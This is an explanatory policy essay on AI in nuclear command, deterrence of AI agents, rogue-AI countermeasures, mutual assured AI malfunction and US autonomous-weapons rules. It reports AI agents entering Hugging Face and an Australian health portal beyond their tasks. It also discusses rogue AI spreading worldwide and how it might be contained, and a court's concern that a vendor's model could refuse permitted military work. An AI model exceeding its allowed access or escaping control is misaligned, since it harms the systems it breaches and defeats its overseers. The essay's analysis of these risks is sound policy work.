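Suppose an attacker would gain 100 by destroying the American government but lose 1,000 if the United States retaliated. It should hold back if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of retaliation. A dead hand that raised this chance from 80 to 99 per cent would not change the attacker's decision. It would matter only if, without it, the attacker was almost sure of escaping retaliation.

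Submarines make that kind of confidence hard to justify. The United States has 14 that carry nuclear missiles, and those at sea would survive an attack that destroyed the White House and every silo. But their crews need an order to fire, and Lowther and McGiffin's best point is that the chain of command is easier to destroy than the weapons.

A state can protect its chain of command without a dead hand. If the US president is killed, a legal successor takes over, and the military has aircraft that can serve as command posts and relay orders to submarines. The Pentagon's plans to maintain and modernize nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) will cost an estimated $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) argued for giving up launch on warning and building a command system that could still order retaliation after an attack. That would address the fear that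 an attack could prevent retaliation, while leaving the decision to a person.

Relying on submarines would be less attractive if an enemy could track them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, warns that AI able to locate submarines and mobile launchers could give states more reason to strike first. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from an American weapons laboratory that recommends truck-mounted missiles as insurance. These missiles would be expensive but would not launch automatically.

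A dead hand would also be dangerous to own. A hacker could trigger a launch by feeding the system convincing signs of an attack, without taking control of the missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a third party might use this to start a war between two of its enemies. Even without a hacker, a system with one chance in 10,000 of launching by mistake each year would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so over 50 years, which is a lot of risk for a small gain in deterrence.

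Automated retaliation can also remove the chance to stop a conflict from escalating. An enemy might fire one missile by accident, or attack a single base and then ask for a ceasefire. A president could respond with a small strike or a phone call. An automated system could respond in these ways only if its designers had foreseen the situation and its sensors could recognise it.

A system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, should avoid most false alarms. But a system that has to launch before the warheads land must act on warning alone.

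### How likely an alarm is to be real

Nuclear attacks are far rarer than the missiles that Patriot faced in 2003, so even a very good warning system will mostly raise false alarms. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

(*d* × *a*) ÷ (*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

Here *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the chance that the system detects an attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. As an invented example, suppose *a* is one in a million, *d* is 99 per cent and *f* is one in 10,000, or about one false alarm every 27 years. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore 99 in 10,099, or about 1 per cent.

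The American system reduces this problem by comparing two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The table is based on the assumptions that each is as good as the sensor above and that an alarm counts only if both report an attack.

| Sensors | Real alarms in 100 million days | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
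| One | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, when 1 in 100 false alarms fools both | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two, when 1 in 10 false alarms fools both | 98 | 1,001 | 9% |

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the two share software or a data link, a single fault can affect both, and most of the benefit disappears.

The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the chance of an attack that day was one in 1,000 because a war had already begun, an alarm from a single sensor would be 91 per cent likely to be real. But someone has to estimate the one-in-1,000 figure, because the sensor can't measure it. Even at 91 per cent, retaliating on the alarm would carry a 9 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

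### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. The error entered downstream of the sensors, so screens in several command centres showed the same false attack, an extreme case of linked errors. Officers had access to the raw satellite and radar data, so they were able to check it, find no missiles, and end the alert within minutes.

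On 26 September 1983, Oko, a new Soviet satellite system, reported five American missiles, probably because sunlight was reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He didn't think the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars didn't confirm the launches. His reasoning was good, but he later said he had been only about half sure. He also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have caught the error without him.

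On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The rocket was real, but it carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase before the military could see that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia. Seeing that took a few minutes of waiting, and another sensor would only have confirmed that the rocket existed. Some analysts doubt that Yeltsin ever came close to ordering a launch.

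These cases don't prove that people are reliable, because if someone had made the wrong choice there might be nobody left to study it. People also cause false alarms. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii pushed the wrong button and warned the whole state of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing the alert. But the officers in 1979 and 1983 looked for evidence outside the system that had raised the alarm, which an automated system could do only if someone had designed it to.

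### AI before the decision

A government can forbid machines from ordering a launch and still use AI in almost every step that leads up to the order, such as detecting missiles, sorting intelligence, planning strikes and drafting advice.

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Kimball (2026) reports in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission. Both statements may be true, since the command does much besides running NC3, but outsiders can't easily tell how far its use of AI extends.

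Su and colleagues note that AI might detect an attack sooner and give leaders more time. They also point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems well.

The danger is that a human could keep the formal decision while machines settled most of what it depended on. Suppose software reports with 97 per cent confidence that a satellite has detected a launch. An intelligence program finds that enemy submarines are behaving unusually, and a planning program ranks four possible responses. An officer has three minutes to present all this, and the president picks the top option. He gives the order himself, so nobody breaks the rule about human control. But he cannot check the 97 per cent figure, and there may be a fifth option he never sees. Automation bias would make him less likely to ask for one.

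AI can also make previously independent errors occur together. If the same model interprets both satellite and radar data, one flaw in it could produce two false reports that seem to confirm each other. In the example above, that could lower the chance that an alarm is real from 99 per cent to 9 per cent without anyone noticing. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are reading, because a chatbot's summary of a conventional military matter can end up in a nuclear briefing. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, which seems like a minimum safeguard.

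Short distances between rivals make the problem worse. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI, though nobody would have time to check its output.

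Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes keeping AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch authority. He would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets or drawing up new strike plans during a war. Disconnection would stop a false alarm from launching missiles directly, but it wouldn't help if the president believed the alarm and gave the order. The president would need time to question the alarm, which is why Kimball and Blair both want to end the reliance on prompt launch. Defenders of prompt launch reply that a president can always choose to wait, and that having the option to launch promptly or wait strengthens deterrence.

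### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

The table shows the nine states' declared policies. The first seven rows come from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Declared policy |
|---|---|
| United States | Will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
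| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) |
| China | Affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); says all relevant weapons systems must be under human control (2025) |
| United Kingdom | Will maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | Will keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, noted again in 2026) |
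| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |
| Israel | Doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons and has no declared policy on their use |
| North Korea | A 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command |

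The American and French promises cover the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision, while India's covers only the decision. Russia's phrase "decisive role" leaves room for machines in other roles. None of the policies quoted here specifies how long a person must have to decide, or how much they must understand. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, complains that the states have not agreed on definitions or held sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice.

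Congress wrote a narrower promise into Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These include the working of the weapons, the checking of orders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Because all three concern the weapons and the orders sent to them, a false warning from an AI system could lead a president to order an attack without compromising any of them.

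North Korea's law gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It also requires a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would do so under standing orders, as American commanders would have done under Furtherance.

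## AI systems that act without any government's orders

Even if machines carried out North Korea's retaliation, they would be following a plan that Kim Jong Un had approved, so other governments can threaten or bargain with him beforehand. When a developer no longer controls an AI system, there is no such person for governments to threaten or bargain with.

In 2026 companies' AI agents entered several outside systems without permission. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 19 June. OpenAI told the agency in charge 83 days later, and the prime minister's office found out nine days after that, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI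 agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

### Whom a threat can reach

No one in the American government ordered an agent into the Australian portal, so threatening that government couldn't have changed what the agent did. Threatening the agent would probably have been useless too. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and an agent with a short task like that may have no use for anything a punishment could take away, while deleting it achieves little if other copies keep running.

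The victim may also punish the wrong government, which weakens deterrence between states because a government that holds back may still be punished. In the deterrence inequality, *q* should therefore be the chance of punishment after an attack minus the chance of punishment without one. In the earlier example of a raid with crewed aircraft, the attacker expected to gain 50 and lose 60, so it did not attack. Suppose its neighbour would punish it 30 per cent of the time anyway, for AI systems' actions. Then *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected cost falls to 45, and the raid looks worthwhile.

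Threats might still work on a system that pursues a goal over months, because a defender could threaten to cut off the computing power, money and accounts it needs. The defender could also offer to let one contained copy keep running if the system reveals where the others are. The system would have to understand the offer and believe it, but people would have a strong reason to break their word once they had found the copies. The defender would also have to consider whether the system was lying. And if a government rewards one system for stopping, others may learn that misbehaviour earns rewards.

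Holding the developer liable is more reliable, since a company has money and managers who can go to prison. Liability wouldn't deter an agent that is already loose, but it gives the company a reason to test and monitor its agents. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach, and his government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether a crime had occurred, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

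A victim can also hold the host state responsible. International law expects a state not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another country, though governments disagree about how this applies to computer networks. The requirement that the state know about the activity is a serious limit. OpenAI's security team recorded the Australian incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, so the American government could hardly have stopped it in June.

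### Ten minutes to decide

Suppose two rival states are in a dispute over a strait. The network that one of them uses to direct its air-defence batteries starts to fail, and technicians find an AI agent at work inside it. If the other state ordered the attack, its aircraft may be on their way. But the agent might belong to that state's army or to a company and have exceeded its task by accident, in which case its operator can still switch it off. Or it might be out of control, with nobody able to switch it off.

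The table shows how the victim's estimate might change as evidence arrives. Each cell gives three figures, for an order, an accident and a loss of control, all based on invented assumptions.

| Time | What the victim learns | Chance of seeing this under each explanation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The network is failing during a dispute | – | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 2:04 | The traces lead straight to the rival's territory | 20%, 60%, 30% | 36%, 55%, 9% |
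| 2:10 | The rival's ships and aircraft haven't moved | 30%, 90%, 90% | 16%, 72%, 12% |
| 5:00 | The same agent is disrupting the rival's own networks | 5%, 20%, 70% | 3%, 61%, 36% |
| Next day | The rival says it has shut the agent down, but the agent keeps spreading | 10%, 5%, 90% | 1%, 9%, 90% |

For the second row, the victim multiplies 60 by 0.2, 30 by 0.6 and 10 by 0.3, which gives 12, 18 and 3. The chance that the attack was ordered is now 12 in 33, or 36 per cent. Obvious traces make an order less likely in this example, because a state that planned the attack would usually try to hide them.

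By 2:10 the victim still sees a 16 per cent chance that the rival ordered the attack. That is far too low to justify bombing anyone but too high to ignore. The evidence that best distinguishes an accident from a loss of control arrives hours later. The record of the task that a person gave the agent might be the most useful evidence of all, but only the rival or a company on its territory can supply it, and either could forge it.

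An attacker could also exploit this reasoning by leaving obvious traces and keeping its aircraft on the ground for an hour. If the victim thinks an attacker would leave such traces as often as a careless operator would, the evidence in the second row slightly raises the chance that the attack was ordered, to 63 per cent.

American officials and analysts faced a similar problem in an exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four times for RAND and described in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and in that case wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But they wanted China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they couldn't do both.

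They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military command networks and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. At 2:10 the victim in the example could do the same by disconnecting the infected part of its network, moving the batteries to backup links and calling the rival.

In the second half of the exercise, the organisers told participants that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread worldwide and didn't communicate. Participants wanted to understand the agents' motives before choosing a response. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the chaos. Real leaders might never get such a clear answer about who was responsible, and couldn't count on getting one within a week.

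### Sisson and Jiang's proposals

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Washington think tank Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed rules for such a crisis in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese security experts.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang proposes red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means so that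 they can't use the same words to justify different practices. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

An agent that has escaped its developer won't follow Sisson's rule. The rule could still help the victim interpret an attack, because if both governments kept to it, an agent's attack on a nuclear network would more likely be an accident. But a government could break the rule in secret and then cite it as proof of innocence. A safer rule would also hold each government responsible for its agents' attacks, whether or not anyone ordered them.

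China may not answer the hotline, as happened during the balloon incident of 2023. The Straits Times quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that Chinese officials won't talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. If a company takes 83 days to tell the victim, as OpenAI did in Australia, an official who answers the hotline in the first ten minutes may deny the incident in good faith. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. That seems more urgent than the hotline. Neither government had publicly endorsed the two researchers' proposals when they appeared. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication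 channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing announced an official channel later that month, and this channel resembles Jiang's hotline.

### What could stop a rogue AI that had spread worldwide

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered a much worse case, in which an uncontrolled system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. He examined three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

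| Option | Intended effect | Collateral damage | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on | Widespread loss of power, communications and computing; possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield much of the equipment |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate | Disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces | The internet has too many alternative routes |
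| Specialised AI tools | One kind uses up the computing power the AI needs; another hunts and deletes it | Less destructive, but people might lose control of the tools too | The tools are speculative |

A nuclear explosion at a suitable height would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. These would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers. The AI might also survive on shielded machines while people lost the computers they needed to fight it.

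The United States has some advantage in shutting down the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the internet physically would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

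Vermeer thinks AI tools for hunting a rogue AI look more promising than the other options. A hunting program could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a program restricted enough for people to control might be too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. Some of this pessimism comes from his selection rules, which exclude local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, the obvious response to an agent that hasn't spread far. They also exclude attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, although he calls these alternatives "likely critical elements" of an overall strategy. The study is a good reason not to rely on a last-minute global fix, but it leaves open whether threats or offers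 could influence an AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

One way to prevent such a crisis is to stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang expect states to do this by threatening each other. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

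The argument starts with a state that sees a rival trying to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome gives the state a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, each government would hold back from seeking dominance. The threat is aimed at leaders, who can be deterred, and it applies before an uncontrolled system exists.

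The sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then to the bombing of data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It also points out that stability depends on each side being able to detect and sabotage the other's projects. If a state has a 70 per cent chance of detecting a secret project, and its sabotage stops half of the projects it detects, the project still has a 65 per cent chance of going ahead. A government that thought success would bring world dominance might well accept those odds.

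Red lines are also harder to set for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear test is a distinct event that other countries can detect, but AI systems improve in small steps, and the same data centre can train a medical model one month and a military one the next. A government may cross a vague line without meaning to, or creep towards it to see whether anyone responds. If the line is precise, such as a set amount of computing power, developers may find ways to build more capable systems without crossing it.

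The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to escalation. As AI projects get better at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat of a missile attack might be the only one left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Even covert sabotage could escalate if the victim misreads it. If an AI agent breaks into an AI company because of a malfunction, the break-in could look like a rival's sabotage, and a company whose project has failed through its own mistakes may suspect foreign sabotage. MAIM would make such mistakes more likely by giving governments a reason to expect attacks.

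It is also unclear whether AI could give one country lasting dominance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt it, but warn that fear of American dominance could still provoke a preventive attack. They suggest that the United States credibly promise never to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They admit that rivals may doubt the United States would keep such a promise once it was far stronger or had different leaders. Still, a rival that isn't sure dominance is possible needs less reassurance than one that expects to be dominated soon.

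In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather make the United States more resilient to whatever advanced AI brings than try to win the AI race or slow it down. Any such effort would include backup networks and spare command links, which an air-defence crew could use before anyone knew who had sent an AI agent.

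## National rules on who may authorize autonomous fire

Even when an air-defence crew has working command links, its rules of engagement determine whether it may leave its guns on automatic at the time. But the armed forces must first be allowed to own the weapon, and in the United States the Pentagon makes that decision under Directive 3000.09.

### One drone's path through the directive

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that would search 400 square kilometres for two hours and destroy any mobile missile launcher it recognised. Officials would first classify the drone as autonomous, because the operator would choose an area and a type of target but not a particular launcher.

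The next question is whether the weapon needs a "senior review", in which three of the Pentagon's top officials must approve it. The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. The table shows how the department's rules apply to some hypothetical proposals.

| Proposed weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that aims itself but fires only at targets an operator has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
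| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | It defends people against a sudden or massed attack |
| The same gun, set to fire at people near the fence | Yes | The exemption covers only "materiel" targets |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed patrol boat from drones | No | A separate exemption covers deployed uncrewed vessels |
| Drone that finds enemy radars and only jams them | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force on equipment |
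| Drone that hunts missile launchers and destroys them | Yes | It picks its own targets and isn't a local defence |

A gun with both a manual and an automatic mode counts as autonomous, even if its crew expects to use only the manual one.

The exemption for defensive weapons is broader than it looks because it covers weapons that target "materiel," which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as military equipment in general. That seems to include crewed aircraft, so a new system much like Patriot could skip the senior review, even though Patriots killed three friendly aircrew in 2003. The new system would still need testing and a legal review, and officials would have to record why it was exempt.

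The Army can experiment with the launcher-hunting drone, but Breaking Defense explains that the drone needs approval before it moves from research into formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the drone can't stay within those limits, it has to stop or ask its operator what to do, and if jamming prevents it from asking, it has to stop.

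Before the Army fields the drone, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place and the three officials review it again, this time looking for test results instead of plans. They must confirm that trained operators can use the drone lawfully, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings that could make it fail.

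If the Army later wants the drone to attack fuel trucks or search towns, it needs both reviews again, because the targets or the surroundings would "substantially differ" from those already approved. Substantial changes to the software also require both reviews. This rule suits weapons that get a major upgrade every few years, but a target-recognition model that engineers retrain every month could change a great deal through small updates, none of which looks substantial by itself.

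In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the Army would still have to meet the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon, review its legality and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the officials wouldn't have to confirm that it had done so.

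Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public doesn't know how many weapons have passed or whether any has failed.

### No human in the loop required

The American directive has never required a human to approve each attack, though many people, including some officers, believe it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorise the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong. If the three officials approve the launcher-hunting drone, it can attack launchers that no human has seen.

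Statements from officials prolong the confusion. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. That may well describe current practice, but the statement leaves "critical" undefined, and the department could change its practice at any time without amending the directive.

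### A new doctrine and a missing directive

The official was responding to questions about a new edition of the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, which anticipates less human control. The doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved the new edition in April 2026 but didn't publish it; Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy. It describes today's systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

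These passages come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they forecast a change and don't authorise any weapon. Still, doctrine influences what the services train for and ask industry to build. The document acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, as NDTV notes, doesn't supply them.

On 5 June President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and required him to review it every year after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's broader policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

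The memorandum doesn't specify whether a human must approve an attack. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervised weapon that fires on its own could meet that definition, so the Pentagon could loosen the directive considerably without disobeying the president. It could also keep the current standard and only shorten the reviews.

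The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated directive or announced that it has issued one. It may have missed the deadline or withheld the new version. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never become public. For now, the 2023 directive is the latest public version.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the memorandum to object to the rush. One of his arguments is that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, and whether allies were told when autonomous weapons crossed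 their territory.

The Pentagon may also struggle to apply the rules it already has. The 2023 directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's "responsible AI" principles. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said the requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, not all the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and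 had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

### Faster approval of counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has sped up a different set of approvals. On 28 September 2026 he signed a memo on weapons that stop small drones, and the department issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo does not give permission to shoot more freely, though it is easy to read it that way.

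Before a base can switch on a new counter-drone gun, it needs several clearances that have nothing to do with any particular target. Someone must allow the gun's computer onto the military network and assign its radar a frequency. Safety officers must check that the gun won't endanger its own crew, and lawyers must review it as a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes how the memo shortens each step:

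- A single process for the whole department should cut network approval from months to days or weeks.
- Officials will look for faster ways to assign radio frequencies.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should normally finish within ten days of getting the information they need.

An official who refuses a request has to explain why in writing. If nobody answers within 30 days, the request is still not approved, and the base has to tell the secretary's office.

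The memo does not settle who may fire. According to the Department of War's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, it leaves the rules for operational use unchanged, including the law that governs how the military may act against drones over its facilities in the United States. A base in Texas might get its gun in three weeks instead of six months, but its commander would have the same authority as before to shoot down a drone over the motorway outside the fence.

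The memo also doesn't amend Directive 3000.09, though a supervised counter-drone gun at a staffed base would usually be exempt from the senior review. That makes the ordinary safety checks more important, but the memo directs officials to reuse earlier test results and to grant interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is "low or manageable". Reusing results is sensible if a second base has the same gun and surroundings, but a gun that proved safe on a desert range may be dangerous beside an airport.

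### What Congress has asked to know

Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The fiscal 2024 defence authorization act requires the department to tell the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, so some members may know more than the public about the missing update. The fiscal 2025 act added yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved or deployed. The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress of waivers.

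The requirement to notify Congress of waivers matters because without it, a deputy secretary could exempt a weapon from review and nobody outside the Pentagon would know. But members of Congress can't veto a waiver, and notifying them doesn't stop the weapon from going into use. None of the three acts requires a human to approve an attack.

A 2026 Senate bill, which had not become law by October, deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Such reports could reveal faults in software used in weapons, but they wouldn't determine who may authorise fire. Congress was also considering the Autonomous Warfare Command in December, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for it in the annual defence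 bill as weak.

### The Anthropic dispute

With few limits set in law, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried to set one by contract. It began supplying the models to the Pentagon in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 the department insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to The Vanguard USA's account of the company's court filing, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

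Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" a demand for unrestricted use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also accepted that the military, not a company, makes operational decisions, and said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

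In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had traditionally applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department, though other agencies could still use it. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so the company sued in two courts and got opposite results.

In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority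 reasoned that because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the department considered necessary and permitted. The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).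 Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but Anthropic is not elected. A commander also can't rely on a tool that might fail to carry out a lawful order during a battle because of a company's policy. NSPM-11 makes this a general rule by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or change it without approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed.

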